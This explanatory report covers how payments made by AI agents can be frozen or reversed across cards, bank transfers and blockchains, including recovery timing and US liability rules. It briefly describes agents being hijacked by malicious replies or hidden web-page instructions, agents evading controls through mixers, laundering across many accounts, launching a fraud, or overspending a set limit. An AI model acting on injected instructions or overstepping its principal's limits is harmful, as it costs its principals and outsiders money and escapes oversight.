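# Freezing and Reversing Transactions Made by AI Agents

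## How AI agents hold money, and what undoing a payment means

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Some agents now order groceries, buy data by the request or trade cryptocurrency, and some hold a balance from one day to the next. An agent's principal is the person or company it acts for. A payment rail is the system that moves the money, such as a card network, a bank transfer scheme or a blockchain.

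There are established ways to stop or reverse a payment that goes wrong. Through a chargeback, a cardholder can dispute a purchase and get the money back through the card network. A court can issue a freezing order, which forbids someone to dispose of assets before judgment. Various legal claims, loosely called clawbacks, seek to recover value from people who have already received it. Companies that issue stablecoins, which are blockchain tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, can often freeze the tokens at a particular address. Most of these remedies require someone to make a complaint, someone to answer it, and a business between them that can act. How much an AI agent disrupts this arrangement depends first on how it got the ability to spend money.

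### Who holds the money

AI agents currently hold nothing in their own name. *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet* (Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026), written by practising lawyers, treats an AI agent as a delegated tool of its principal, not as an independent legal actor. The law of agency fits imperfectly because it usually defines an agent as someone who can consent to act, and the paper considers it an open question whether software can. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a US model law, has a simpler category, the "electronic agent", which is a program that initiates actions without an individual reviewing them. Bills in Argentina and Delaware would create companies for AI systems to run, but both were still proposals in August 2026, according to Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026).

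The most conservative arrangement is a delegated card. The bank or card network issues a substitute card number, called a token, that works only for the agent and often only up to a set amount. The principal remains the cardholder. The issuing bank can decline any payment, the network can refuse to carry it, and the principal can cancel the token without cancelling the underlying card.

An agent with access to a bank account is in much the same position. It works through the principal's login or, where open-banking rules exist, through a licensed firm that the principal has authorized to start payments. The principal is the bank's customer, and the bank can refuse a transfer or hold it for checks before sending the money.

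Cryptocurrency moves when someone signs a transfer with a private key, a secret number that controls an address. In a custodial wallet, a company such as an exchange keeps the key and signs when instructed, but it can refuse. The account holder is whoever opened the account, normally the principal. Outsiders may struggle to tell whose money a wallet holds. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms keeping wallets for many agents top them up from a single treasury, so on the public ledger one company appears to fund them all.

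With self-custody, the agent's software holds the key or can use it without asking for approval. No institution has opened an account, so there is no account holder in the ordinary sense; the principal owns the tokens, if anybody does. Nobody is in place to refuse a transfer when the agent signs it. A principal who kept a copy of the key can move the funds out first, and one who controls the machine can switch it off. Otherwise, the opportunities to intervene come later. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, place them with stablecoin issuers and at the exchanges and cash machines where cryptocurrency is exchanged for ordinary money. They add that a user, or an agent that learns how, can avoid these controls by using lax exchanges or mixers, which are services that obscure where funds came from.

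A balance can also be held in a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves assets by its own rules. The code determines who can withdraw the assets, but a court would have to work out who owns them from the surrounding facts. Developers who kept an administrator's key or a pause function can block a transfer. If they kept neither, in most cases nobody can change the program, including the developers.

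A control point is anyone with the technical power to stop or move value. A card payment passes through several, while a payment from a self-custodied wallet may pass through none until the tokens reach an exchange. Product labels don't reliably show which case applies, because an agent's "wallet" may be either custodial or self-custodied. In discussing liability for sanctions breaches, Enzer and colleagues suggest asking who funded the wallet, who set the agent's permissions, who controlled the signing and who could have blocked the transaction. These questions are also useful when trying to recover a payment.

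### One payment on three rails

Suppose an agent pays $40 by card for market data. In the first step, authorisation, the seller's bank sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card, which approves it within a second or two and sets $40 aside. No money has moved yet, and the seller can still void the sale. In the next step, clearing, the seller submits the final amount, often in a batch at the end of the day, and the network works out what each bank owes the others. Settlement, the movement of money between the banks, commonly takes one to three business days. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites this delay as a reason why cards suit agents badly. A payment reaches finality when the rules of its rail no longer let anyone cancel it, and a card payment stays open to chargeback for months after settlement.

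An instant bank transfer does all of this in seconds. The payer's bank checks the instruction and the balance, the recipient's bank confirms that it can credit the account, and the scheme moves money between the two banks for that single payment. The European SEPA Instant scheme requires the whole process to finish within ten seconds. The transfer is then final, and the recipient can spend the money at once. The payer's bank may ask for the money back, but whether it gets it generally depends on the recipient's consent, or on proof of fraud and some money being left in the account.

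On a blockchain, the signature authorises the payment. The computers that run the network check that the signature is valid and that the address has the funds, but not whether the payment is sensible. One of them then adds the transfer to a block, which both clears and settles it. The transfer becomes harder to reverse as the network adds more blocks after it. Bitcoin users traditionally wait for six blocks, about an hour, while Ethereum's design since 2022 gives formal finality in roughly thirteen minutes. Sellers of small items rarely wait that long. Once a transfer is final, there is no procedure for cancelling it and nobody to apply to.

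A payment rail can't reverse a final payment, but a court can still order the seller to send $40 back. That new payment undoes the effect of the old one without erasing it, so reversibility is a matter of degree. A newsletter essay, *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, grades it by how likely recovery is, how long it takes and what it costs. It ranks card payments as the easiest to reverse, bank wires in the middle, and most blockchain transfers and instant rails without a clawback as the hardest. This is one practitioner's rough ordering, but the three measures describe reversibility better than a yes or no.

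### x402 and AP2

x402, a payment system designed for AI agents, puts a stablecoin payment inside an ordinary web request. The US cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched it in May 2025. When a program requests something from a server, the server replies with a price and the web status code 402, "Payment Required". The program then signs an authorisation and repeats the request. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, broadcasts the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee. Ling and colleagues point out that the facilitator only relays money to the named seller and never returns any, so a refund depends on the seller's goodwill. However, Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, found that 99.6% of x402 value moves in a single stablecoin, USDC, whose issuer can freeze it.

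The headline numbers for x402 can overstate real payments. Hodge counts about $52.7 million over 198.9 million settlements on three blockchains from May 2025 to September 2026. On Base, Coinbase's network and the busiest of the three, Ling and colleagues found 136.7 million settlements worth $44.1 million between September 2025 and June 2026, an average of about 32 cents. But 21% of those settlements were fictitious, with money returning to the wallet or closed group it came from, and another 64% stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets. Between $188,000 and $20.3 million reached an independent party. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million settlements on Base in the thirty days to early August 2026, worth $639,049 in total.

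It is even harder to tell how much of this comes from AI agents, since an ordinary script leaves an identical record. After removing self-payments and other suspicious flows, Hodge was left with $25.6 million, of which between 0.6% and 7.5% looked agentic, or less than $2 million even at the upper figure. Hodge assumes that a real agent varies what it buys, and concedes that the test may miss agents that pay one service repeatedly.

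AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, addresses the different problem of proving what the user authorised. It can work with cards or stablecoins, and Stellar, the foundation behind another blockchain, reports that Google has built x402 into it. The core of AP2 is the mandate, a tamper-evident digital document. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, explains that a user who wants the agent to shop alone first signs an open mandate. The agent later makes the purchase under closed mandates tied to one particular checkout, and receipts complete the record. These records can help settle a dispute about what each party saw, though Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) stresses that they don't help a user whose agent bought something unapproved.

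No comparable count exists for AP2 payments, because they don't have to be recorded on a public ledger. The potential audience is large. In November 2026 Google began rolling out a mode of its Gemini assistant that completes purchases within spending caps. Newsroom America files the announcement under AP2.

### Error, hijack and wrongdoing

Marino and Juels sort the harms that agents can do by cause: error, misuse by bad actors, and misalignment, where the AI pursues something other than what people intended. Sorting harms by who lost and who gained is more useful for recovering money, and it gives slightly different categories. The agent may make a mistake, an outsider may hijack it, or the agent or its operator may be the wrongdoer.

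The best-known error was made by Lobstar Wilde, a trading agent. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, launched it in February 2026 with a self-managed wallet holding $50,000 of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and the goal of reaching $1 million. Strangers created a token named after the agent, $LOBSTAR, and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. When a user on X asked for 4 SOL to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent meant to send a small tip but sent all its $LOBSTAR, about 53 million tokens. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* values the transfer at roughly $441,000 and the intended tip at $300 to $320. Marino and Juels instead give $450,000 and $100, and the agent's own post put the tip at $4.

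The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, attributes the transfer to a misread request. Pash's technical account is more specific and more convincing. A crash had wiped the agent's working memory, including its record of a large allocation it already owned. After the restart, it bought a few tokens for the tip, found 52 million in its balance, treated them all as the new purchase, and sent them all. Nobody had broken in, and the signature was valid. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes, but got only around $40,000 because there were so few buyers.

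When an agent makes this kind of error, the principal has to ask for the money back from someone who may have done nothing wrong, and the payment record looks normal. If the agent was hijacked, the principal has a much stronger claim, but it is against a thief, who is much less likely to be found.

In March 2025 an attacker took about 55 ether, worth some $100,000, from AIXBT, an agent that posts commentary on cryptocurrency markets. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) describes two malicious replies that prompted the transfer. The agent's maintainer insisted that the losses were "not a result of agent manipulation" and that the intruder had got into the dashboard used to control the agent. Whether someone tricked an agent into paying or broke into its controls could matter a good deal to a bank or a court deciding whether a payment was authorised. No technical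 breakdown was published that day, and The Block did not rule out a scam. The team paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved its keys. These steps protected the remaining funds, but The Block reported no recovery of the ether already taken.

When the agent or its operator does wrong, the victim is an outsider, and the principal, who in the other cases would be the first to call the bank, may have the most to lose from a reversal. Marino and Juels imagine an operator who tells an agent to grow its cryptocurrency however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Even if the operator never wanted a fraud, the victims need someone to act against the operator's wishes, or against software that no operator can stop.

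### What it takes to undo a payment

Restoration means putting things back exactly as they were, while compensation means paying for or offsetting a harm that remains. With a dollar balance the two are nearly the same, since any $40 is as good as the original. With other assets they can be very different. To restore Lobstar Wilde's wallet, someone would have had to return 53 million tokens that the recipient no longer owned. Compensating for the loss would have required choosing a price: the $441,000 the tokens were worth at the time of the transfer, the $40,000 the recipient actually got, or the nearly $550,000 they were worth when SolanaFloor wrote its report. Trading fees from the publicity lifted the wallet above $300,000 by the end of the weekend, which offset much of the loss without anybody giving anything back.

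Returning the money can also leave some effects of a payment in place. AIXBT's token fell by more than 21% on the day of the theft, and returning the 55 ether would not have compensated holders who sold. A buyer who gets a refund for market data still has the data.

Both kinds of remedy depend on four conditions:

- someone notices in time;
- someone answerable can be named;
- a control point can be reached;
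- the value is still there.

A bad payment is harder to notice when no person approved it. Hodge observes that agent payments fall below nearly every value threshold and exceed nearly every count threshold, so monitoring tuned to human habits fails on both measures. An error can also look like a successful purchase. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive* gives the example of an agent that buys thousands of price quotes from a service whose data is out of date. Each payment clears and each quote looks plausible, and the agent has no independent figures to check them against.

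Identifying who is responsible for a payment is routine with a card or bank account, because an institution has checked the customer's identity. On x402, the address that submits the transaction belongs to the facilitator. Ling and colleagues could recover the address that signed, but the ledger doesn't record who controls it. Owners can claim their agents in registries, but Hodge reports that registration is voluntary and that most participants don't register. Hadfield and colleagues conclude that people harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse.

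Knowing who the parties to a payment are may help little if nobody can hold or freeze the money. Lobstar Wilde's principal was publicly known and the recipient had a public X account, but the transfer didn't go through a bank that could have held it. Conversely, a stablecoin issuer may be able to freeze an address even when nobody knows who owns it.

A claimant who wants compensation may still be able to recover it from the defendant's other assets if the wallet is empty, but one who wants the asset itself has to reach it before it is sold or transferred. Occasionally the asset still exists but no one can use it. For example, an agent can send tokens to the correct address on the wrong blockchain, where the recipient's deposit system or smart contract doesn't exist. The ledger then shows the full amount at that address, though there may be no one able to move it.

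## How speed decides whether money can be recovered

Stopping a payment takes time in three stages. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, someone with the power to intervene has to decide to do so, and a bank, exchange or issuer has to carry out the decision. A freeze or recall can succeed only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out < time to exit

where the exit time is how long the value takes to leave the last control point. The clock starts when the payment leaves the payer.

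Because the delays add up, shortening the smallest one barely helps. A card issuer can block a card within seconds, but that does little for a principal who first checks the account at the end of the month. Needing a court order delays the decision by hours or more. The deadline applies only to catching the money itself, not to chargebacks or claims on a defendant's other assets.

Stolen money often leaves bit by bit, so recovery depends on the share still within reach when the freeze takes effect. Suppose a thief receives $100,000 and half of whatever remains leaves reachable accounts every ten minutes. After *t* minutes, the share left is 2^(−*t*/10). A freeze after twenty minutes catches $25,000, and one after thirty minutes catches $12,500. After an hour, only 1/64, or about 1.6%, is left. Cutting the response time from thirty minutes to twenty therefore saves another $12,500, while cutting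 it from three hours to two saves only about $24.

Now suppose the receiving bank holds the payment for 24 hours before anyone can spend it, which extends the deadline for recovering it. The same one-hour response then recovers all $100,000, while a response that takes 25 hours again recovers 1.6%.

### How fast money leaves bank accounts

The best published figures on bank transfers come from the accounts of money mules, people who knowingly or unknowingly let criminals pass money through their accounts. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025) examined £7.2 million that left known mule accounts at Lloyds Bank between 17 June and 11 August 2024. Nearly 28% of the money entering the accounts left within 15 minutes, and a further 25% within an hour. Less than 15% remained after 24 hours.

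The money left more slowly than in the worked example, and the rate was not constant. At the pace of the first 15 minutes, half the money would be gone in about 32 minutes. Over the rest of the day after the first hour, the remaining money took closer to 14 hours to halve. A bank that acts within an hour would find about 47% of the money, and one that acts the next day would still find some, but less than a third of that.

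These figures come from a single bank, which also funded the research, and cover only the mules it had identified. Money that has left the first account may still be within reach. Some 57% of the outgoing payments used Faster Payments, the UK's instant transfer system, so another bank or payment firm received the money and could in principle freeze it. About a tenth left as cash. Each further transfer brings in another institution that has to notice the fraud and decide whether to act. In *Proceeds of fraud*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority criticises some firms that received fraudulent funds for responding too slowly to alerts from other institutions.

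In the United States, the FBI's Recovery Asset Team asks banks to freeze accounts that have received fraudulent transfers. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the team handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion in 2025 and got 58% of the money frozen ($679 million). The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives a rate of 61% for domestic transfers. Subtracting those cases from the total leaves about 52% for international transfers. The domestic rate was higher in 2023, at 71% ($538 million of $758 million). Faster payments could explain the fall, but so could a change in the kinds of fraud the team handles.

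The 58% success rate overstates most victims' chances because it covers only cases that met the team's criteria, and frozen money has not yet been returned to the victim. The totals also mix quick and slow reports, so they can't show how much an hour's delay reduces the chance of recovery. The only guidance on that is officials' rules of thumb. FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, is most likely to recover wire transfers when victims report them to law enforcement within 72 hours. In KSL NewsRadio's *Scam victims may have a chance to recover stolen money* (2026), the head of the FBI's Salt Lake City office said victims should ideally report within 48 hours, and that $16 million of the $19 million reported to the office so far that year had been returned. The process generally doesn't work for cryptocurrency or payment apps.

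The estimate is much shorter for instant payments. An Indian police specialist quoted in The Chenab Times' *Act within golden hour to recover money lost in cyber fraud* (2025) said that victims used to have two or three days but now have "barely 60 minutes" with UPI, India's instant payment system. This is one officer's experience, though it fits the Lloyds figures reasonably well.

In an FBI case from April 2025, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to a fraudster's account. The Recovery Asset Team had flagged the account a month earlier after a complaint involving another victim, so the receiving bank noticed the wire almost immediately and queried it, and the sending bank recalled it.

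### How fast stolen cryptocurrency moves

Global Ledger's *The 2026 Laundering Race Report* (2026) covers 255 cryptocurrency hacks in 2025, with losses of $4.04 billion. Global Ledger, which sells monitoring software to exchanges, traced the funds on public blockchains and compared when they moved with when each hack was first publicly reported.

In the fastest case, the stolen funds moved again after two seconds. The average time to the first transfer was about 17 hours, but a few slow cases pull that figure up. In the second half of the year, 58% of first transfers came within 15 minutes. Public disclosure took about a day and a half on average, and in 76% of the hacks the money had moved before disclosure.

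The next steps were much slower. Stolen funds took an average of 5.2 days to reach a first exchange or mixer, and 9.3 days to reach the last one. When Global Ledger did its research, 49% of the stolen value had never moved or had stopped moving. Thieves linked to North Korea, who took almost half of the year's total, waited longer than others before the first transfer. They then launder the money in stages over about 45 days, often in transfers of less than $500,000, according to Yellow's *Chainalysis*, a news report on the tracing firm's figures for 2025.

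Defenders cannot freeze stolen ether while it sits in a self-custodied wallet, even if it stays there for a week. They can use that time to identify the wallet and warn exchanges before the money arrives. Global Ledger counts both exchanges and mixers as endpoints, although an exchange can freeze a deposit and a mixer usually means the trail is lost. Once stolen funds reach an exchange, Global Ledger estimates that exchange staff typically have 10 to 15 minutes to act before the funds move on.

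Global Ledger counts only 9.5% of the value stolen in 2025 as frozen and 6.5% as returned. The frozen total includes $84 million from the Iranian exchange Nobitex, which the attackers deliberately sent to addresses that nobody can spend from. Without that money, the frozen share is about 7.4%.

More recent figures are somewhat better. In *Crypto Hacks H1 2026*, also for Global Ledger, Sypalo and Syrotin (2026) studied 224 hacks with losses of $1.32 billion. Compared with the first half of 2025, the average time from theft to public disclosure fell from 37.2 hours to 17.7, and the average time from disclosure to the first deposit at an exchange or mixer rose from 50.8 hours to 75.5. They suggest that earlier publicity makes thieves more cautious. But the total time from theft to first deposit rose only from 88 hours to 93, so most of the extra time after disclosure came from earlier disclosure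 rather than slower thieves.

The share of stolen value returned rose from 4.6% to 10.9%. Sypalo and Syrotin do not credit this to faster disclosure alone. Three hacks made up 64% of the losses, so one large recovery can change the share a lot. The share also depends on which incidents a firm counts. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High as Losses Fall* lists 207 hacks and $972 million in losses for the same six months.

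### What agents change

None of these measurements isolates money moved by AI agents. The evidence on agents consists of payment counts and a handful of incidents. The recipient of Lobstar Wilde's mistaken transfer had sold the tokens about fifteen minutes later, but that is one case, and it measures the recipient's speed. Marino and Juels describe agents working together at a scale and speed far beyond humans, which is plausible, but they don't measure how quickly agents disperse funds.

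Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, goes further and warns that safeguards that take minutes, hours or days may come too late to stop agents that act in milliseconds. It cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when an automated selling program helped wipe about $1 trillion off share prices in under an hour, and the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, whose customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. Both are reasons to expect fast failures, but the first involved a conventional trading program and the second involved people with phones, so they don't show how fast an AI agent would empty an account.

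Agents may not make the first transfer much faster, because a thief who moves funds two seconds after a hack is almost certainly using a script already. Agents are likely to have a larger effect on the number of payments and on how long it takes someone to notice.

Splitting stolen money among many accounts makes it harder to recover. The FBI reports that criminals who take over a bank account sometimes send 50 or more transfers at once to different accounts at several banks. Suppose the recoverable money halves every ten minutes, as in the earlier example, and an investigator can get one account frozen every ten minutes, starting ten minutes after the theft. If all the money is in one account, the investigator saves half. If the thief has divided it equally among 50 accounts, the first freeze saves half of one share, the next a quarter of another, and so on, for a total of about 2% of the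 money. The last request goes out more than eight hours after the theft. Criminals can do this without AI, but an agent could do it cheaply with thousands of small accounts and adjust the route as banks respond.

Agents can also make payments at any hour. If one makes a bad payment at 2 a.m. and its principal doesn't look until 9 a.m., seven hours pass before anyone begins to decide what to do.

When an agent repeats an error, the loss grows until someone stops it. An agent that wrongly pays 32 cents, about the average x402 payment on Base, once a second will make 28,800 payments worth $9,216 in eight hours. Even if the sellers are honest and still have the money, the principal has to request refunds that are each too small to be worth anyone's time. A spending cap limits this kind of loss more reliably than a fast complaint.

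Some limits on speed apply no matter how fast a decision is made. An agent selling Lobstar Wilde's tokens would have run out of buyers just as the human recipient did. At less than $500,000 a transfer, laundering $100 million takes more than 200 transfers. Software could sign them all in seconds, but someone still has to take the other side of each exchange. A thief may also prefer to wait until investigators lose interest, and an agent would have the same reason to wait. The need for buyers gives victims of small thefts much less protection, since almost any market can absorb a few hundred dollars.

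### Automated detection and false alarms

Software can also shorten the time defenders take to respond. Global Ledger divides the response to a hack into four steps and gives their current average times, and the speeds it believes would stop half of cases or nearly all of them.

| Step | Current average | To stop 50% of cases | To stop 98% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim reports the hack | about 1.5 days | under 24 hours | under 10 minutes |
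| Tracing firm labels the wallets | 1–2 weeks | under 4 hours | under 10 minutes |
| Exchange receives an alert | about 3–5 minutes | under 30 seconds | under 1 second |
| Exchange blocks the funds | under 30 seconds | under 30 seconds | under 1 second |

The targets come from a company selling faster alerts, so the percentages call for some caution, but the current averages are still informative. Reporting and labelling together take at least eight and a half days, while the first stolen funds reach an exchange or mixer after about five. Blocking is already fast, and more than four-fifths of the delay comes from labelling, which means working out which wallets belong to the thief.

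Automation works best when the people in charge have decided beforehand what it should do. In 2026 an attacker inside THORChain, a network for swapping tokens between blockchains, reconstructed one of its private keys. Sypalo and Syrotin report that an automated monitor, which checked whether the network still held enough assets to meet its obligations, halted trading within minutes. Nobody had to be persuaded that the alarm was real. The attack still cost the network $10.7 million of its own funds.

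A program can recognise a shortfall in reserves relatively easily, but an agent's mistaken purchase is harder to detect, especially when the sum is small. *Money Mule Accounts*, a commentary on the Lloyds data by the fraud-software company Outseer, puts the average payment out of a mule account at £532 and warns that anomaly detectors will struggle with such amounts. Agent payments are often a thousand times smaller than that average.

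Even a good detector produces many false alarms when bad payments are rare. Suppose 100 payments in a million are bad, and a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the good ones. It raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in a hundred is right. If staff spend five minutes on each alarm, they need roughly 840 hours to review them all, and the defence is again limited by how fast people can work. If the system blocks every flagged payment automatically, it stops the 99 bad ones in time but also stops 9,999 legitimate ones.

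How much that matters depends on what the system does next. Delaying a 32-cent data purchase for a few minutes does almost no harm, but freezing a company's whole account could stop it from paying wages. A false label on a wallet can spread to every exchange that relies on the same list. Richard Sanders, an investigator quoted by Global Ledger, warns that people can abuse fast community alerts unless a credible party verifies them. He would let investigators use probabilistic labels but keep them out of exchanges' compliance systems. However, the money can leave during verification. A short, automatic delay needs less evidence than a freeze because a mistake does less damage, but it is only possible on payment rails that allow payments to be delayed.

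## Reversing card and bank payments made by an agent

A chargeback can recover a card payment months after the seller has spent the money, because the seller's bank has agreed to the card network's rules and the network can charge that bank. Bank transfers have no such arrangement, and a customer who wants one back usually has to show that the bank should never have made it. For both kinds of payment, a lot depends on whether the customer authorised it, which is awkward to decide when the customer authorised an agent and the agent then did something else.

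### How a chargeback works

The cardholder first complains to the bank that issued the card. The issuer looks for a reason code that fits the complaint. Reason codes are the card network's standard grounds for dispute, and they include fraud, wrong amounts, duplicate charges, and goods that never arrived or differ from their description. For most codes, the issuer has about 120 days from the payment or the expected delivery date to file the dispute.

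The cardholder often gets the money back provisionally at this point. On a credit card, US law lets the cardholder withhold the disputed amount during the investigation, and many issuers post a temporary credit. On a debit card, the money has already left the account, so the bank must either finish its investigation within 10 business days or provisionally return the money. If it returns the money, it generally has up to 45 days from the complaint to finish investigating, or 90 days for card purchases. It can take the credit back if it rejects the claim.

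The network then charges the seller's bank, known as the acquirer, which takes the amount from the seller and usually adds a fee. A seller who disagrees has roughly 30 to 45 days to send evidence, though the seller's payment processor may set an earlier deadline. Proof of delivery can answer a claim that goods never arrived. Visa accepts a different kind of evidence against a claim of fraud: a record of two earlier undisputed payments, between 120 and 365 days old, that share details such as the buyer's device or internet address with the disputed one. Agents may weaken this evidence, because an agent running in a data centre can share an internet address with thousands of others, and a genuine customer who changes agents may no longer match the old records.

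If the issuer rejects the seller's evidence, the two banks exchange a last round of arguments, and either can then ask the network to decide. The loser of this arbitration pays fees that can reach several hundred dollars, so arbitration over a $40 purchase is rare.

| Stage | Usual time allowed | Who is out of pocket |
|---|---|---|
| Cardholder complains | About 120 days | Cardholder |
| Issuer gives provisional credit | Up to 10 business days for US debit cards | Issuer |
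| Network charges the acquirer | Shortly after the issuer files | Seller, or the acquirer if the seller has failed |
| Seller sends evidence | About 30 to 45 days | Seller, until the issuer accepts the evidence |
| Network arbitrates | Weeks to months | The losing side, plus fees |

In a fraud claim, the issuer normally bears the loss instead of the seller if the buyer passed an extra identity check run by the issuer, such as confirming the purchase in a banking app.

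Chargeback rules are contractual rules among banks and sellers, separate from the cardholder's legal rights. An issuer may owe its customer a refund that it can't recover through the network, and it then bears the loss. It may also pursue a chargeback that no law requires, so an agent's principal can get the money back even with a weak legal claim.

### What counts as unauthorised in the United States

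Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50 or the value taken before the issuer is notified, whichever is less. Use is unauthorised when the person using the card has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit from the use. Actual authority is permission the cardholder gave. Apparent authority arises when the cardholder's behaviour leads others to reasonably believe that the person has permission.

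The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* lets state law determine who has authority to use a card. If a cardholder lends a card to a relative or colleague who spends more than agreed, however, the commentary makes the cardholder liable for the whole transaction unless the issuer already knew that this person could no longer use the card. The commentary also protects victims of ordinary online fraud. If someone without authority places an internet order using only the details printed on a card, the cardholder owes nothing, not even $50, because the issuer could not identify who was using it.

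A cardholder can also claim a billing error by writing to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. Billing errors include charges for goods that the cardholder didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, but not complaints about the quality of goods the cardholder accepted. The issuer has at most 90 days to resolve the claim. If the seller did something wrong, the cardholder can also raise any resulting legal claim against the issuer, but only up to the amount still unpaid on that purchase.

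Companies get less protection than consumers. The $50 limit covers business cards, but an issuer can agree on a higher limit with a business that gives cards to ten or more employees. The billing-error rules cover only consumer credit.

Regulation E covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumer accounts. It limits a customer's liability to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it, and to $500 after that. A customer who doesn't report unauthorized transfers within 60 days of receiving a statement can lose everything taken after that period. America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser*, written for the lenders who cover the remaining losses, describes the credit card limits as much more expansive.

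The bigger difference for agents is in the definition of an unauthorised transfer. According to eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, this is a transfer that someone other than the customer starts "without actual authority" and that brings the customer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave the card or login to, until the customer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* applies this exclusion to a family member or co-worker who exceeds their authority, and makes the customer "fully liable". Under the same comment, however, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the card or login from the customer through fraud or robbery.

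Lawyers disagree about how clearly these rules apply to software. The law firm Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, calls the question of liability between customer and bank "largely settled": customers who share their login or card details are responsible for the resulting payments, whether they shared them with a person or a program. Lande (2026), writing for banks in *New Reg E Liability*, treats the question as open. Lande gives the example of an agent that orders 260 chicken nuggets with its user's debit card, and warns that banks may end up covering the cost of such mistakes. The user would still have to show that the nuggets brought no benefit. Lande adds that a user could claim to have handed over the card details under false pretences.

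Goodwin is probably right about simple mistakes. Regulation E refers to a "person" who received the card details. The company operating the agent is legally a person, and the customer gave it access, so it doesn't help the customer that the software isn't one. If the agent is instead only a tool, like a browser, then the customer made the transfer. Either way, the payment is authorised. The argument about false pretences applies only if the provider lied about its product, and most faulty products don't involve a lie.

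A harder case arises when a hidden instruction on a web page hijacks an agent and makes it send money to a thief. The transfer seems to fit the basic definition of an unauthorised one, because the thief had no permission from the customer and never received the login. But a bank could argue that the agent made the transfer, using access the customer had freely given it. The customer's carelessness shouldn't decide the matter, because Regulation E doesn't let banks increase a customer's liability for negligence. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services attorneys expect agent payments to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

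### Business wires

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that every US state has adopted, governs business transfers. According to Goodwin, it also covers all wire transfers, including those sent by consumers. The most important question under Article 4A is whether the bank followed its security procedure.

A bank and its customer agree in advance how the bank will check that a payment order is genuine, perhaps with a password, a code from a device and a call back for large amounts. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the order binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. The customer can still shift the loss to the bank by proving that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got in through its systems. This exception is little help to a company whose agent was hijacked,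 since the agent is normally one of the company's own systems.

The sender's bank must cancel a wire if the request arrives early enough for the bank to act on it before accepting the order, which in practice means before sending the payment. After that, the banks involved have to agree to the cancellation. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the money, they can cancel only if the order was unauthorised or contained one of three mistakes: a duplicate payment, the wrong recipient, or more money than the recipient was entitled to.

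Under Article 4A, if the bank and customer also agreed on a procedure for detecting erroneous orders, and the customer followed it but the bank didn't, the bank bears the loss that the procedure would have prevented. Without such a procedure, the customer has to pay and then try to recover the money from the recipient.

### An agent that spends $1,000 instead of $200

Suppose a user tells an agent to spend up to $200 on a desk chair, and the agent buys one for $1,000. The seller is honest, the chair matches its description, and it arrives on time.

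On a credit card, the agent is like a relative who borrowed the card and did more with it than the cardholder allowed, so the $50 limit doesn't help the user. The user's best argument is that they never accepted the chair. A user who refuses delivery or returns the chair immediately may persuade the issuer that the charge was a billing error, and the issuer then tries to recover the $1,000 through a chargeback. Goodwin expects the seller to bear the loss in practice. A user who keeps using the chair for a month has a much weaker claim.

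On a debit card, Regulation E makes the user liable for the full $1,000, and the money has already left the account. The bank has to investigate if the user reports an error, but the payment it made matched the card details and amount it was given. The bank can still choose to dispute the charge under the card network's chargeback rules, which also apply to debit purchases. If the user tells the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments and the agent then spends another $1,000, that second payment is unauthorised.

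If the agent pays by wire, the order binds the user as long as the bank followed the security procedure. The user can't rely on the rule about overpaid recipients either, because the seller charged $1,000 for a $1,000 chair. But Article 4A requires the bank to follow a written restriction on which payment orders it may accept. If the user had told the bank in writing to accept nothing above $200, and the bank had agreed, the bank would bear the loss.

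| | Credit card | Debit card | Wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the $1,000 payment unauthorised? | Probably not | No, unless the bank already knew the agent's access had ended | It binds the user if the bank followed its procedure |
| Best remaining ground | The user didn't accept the goods | A voluntary chargeback by the bank | A limit that the bank had agreed to enforce |
| Who pays if that works | Usually the seller | Usually the seller | The bank |

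The results differ, but the $200 limit had no effect on any of the three rails because only the user and the agent knew about it. If the issuer had known, it could have declined the $1,000 charge. The limit also has to cover total spending, because an agent could spend $1,000 in five $200 purchases without exceeding a per-payment limit.

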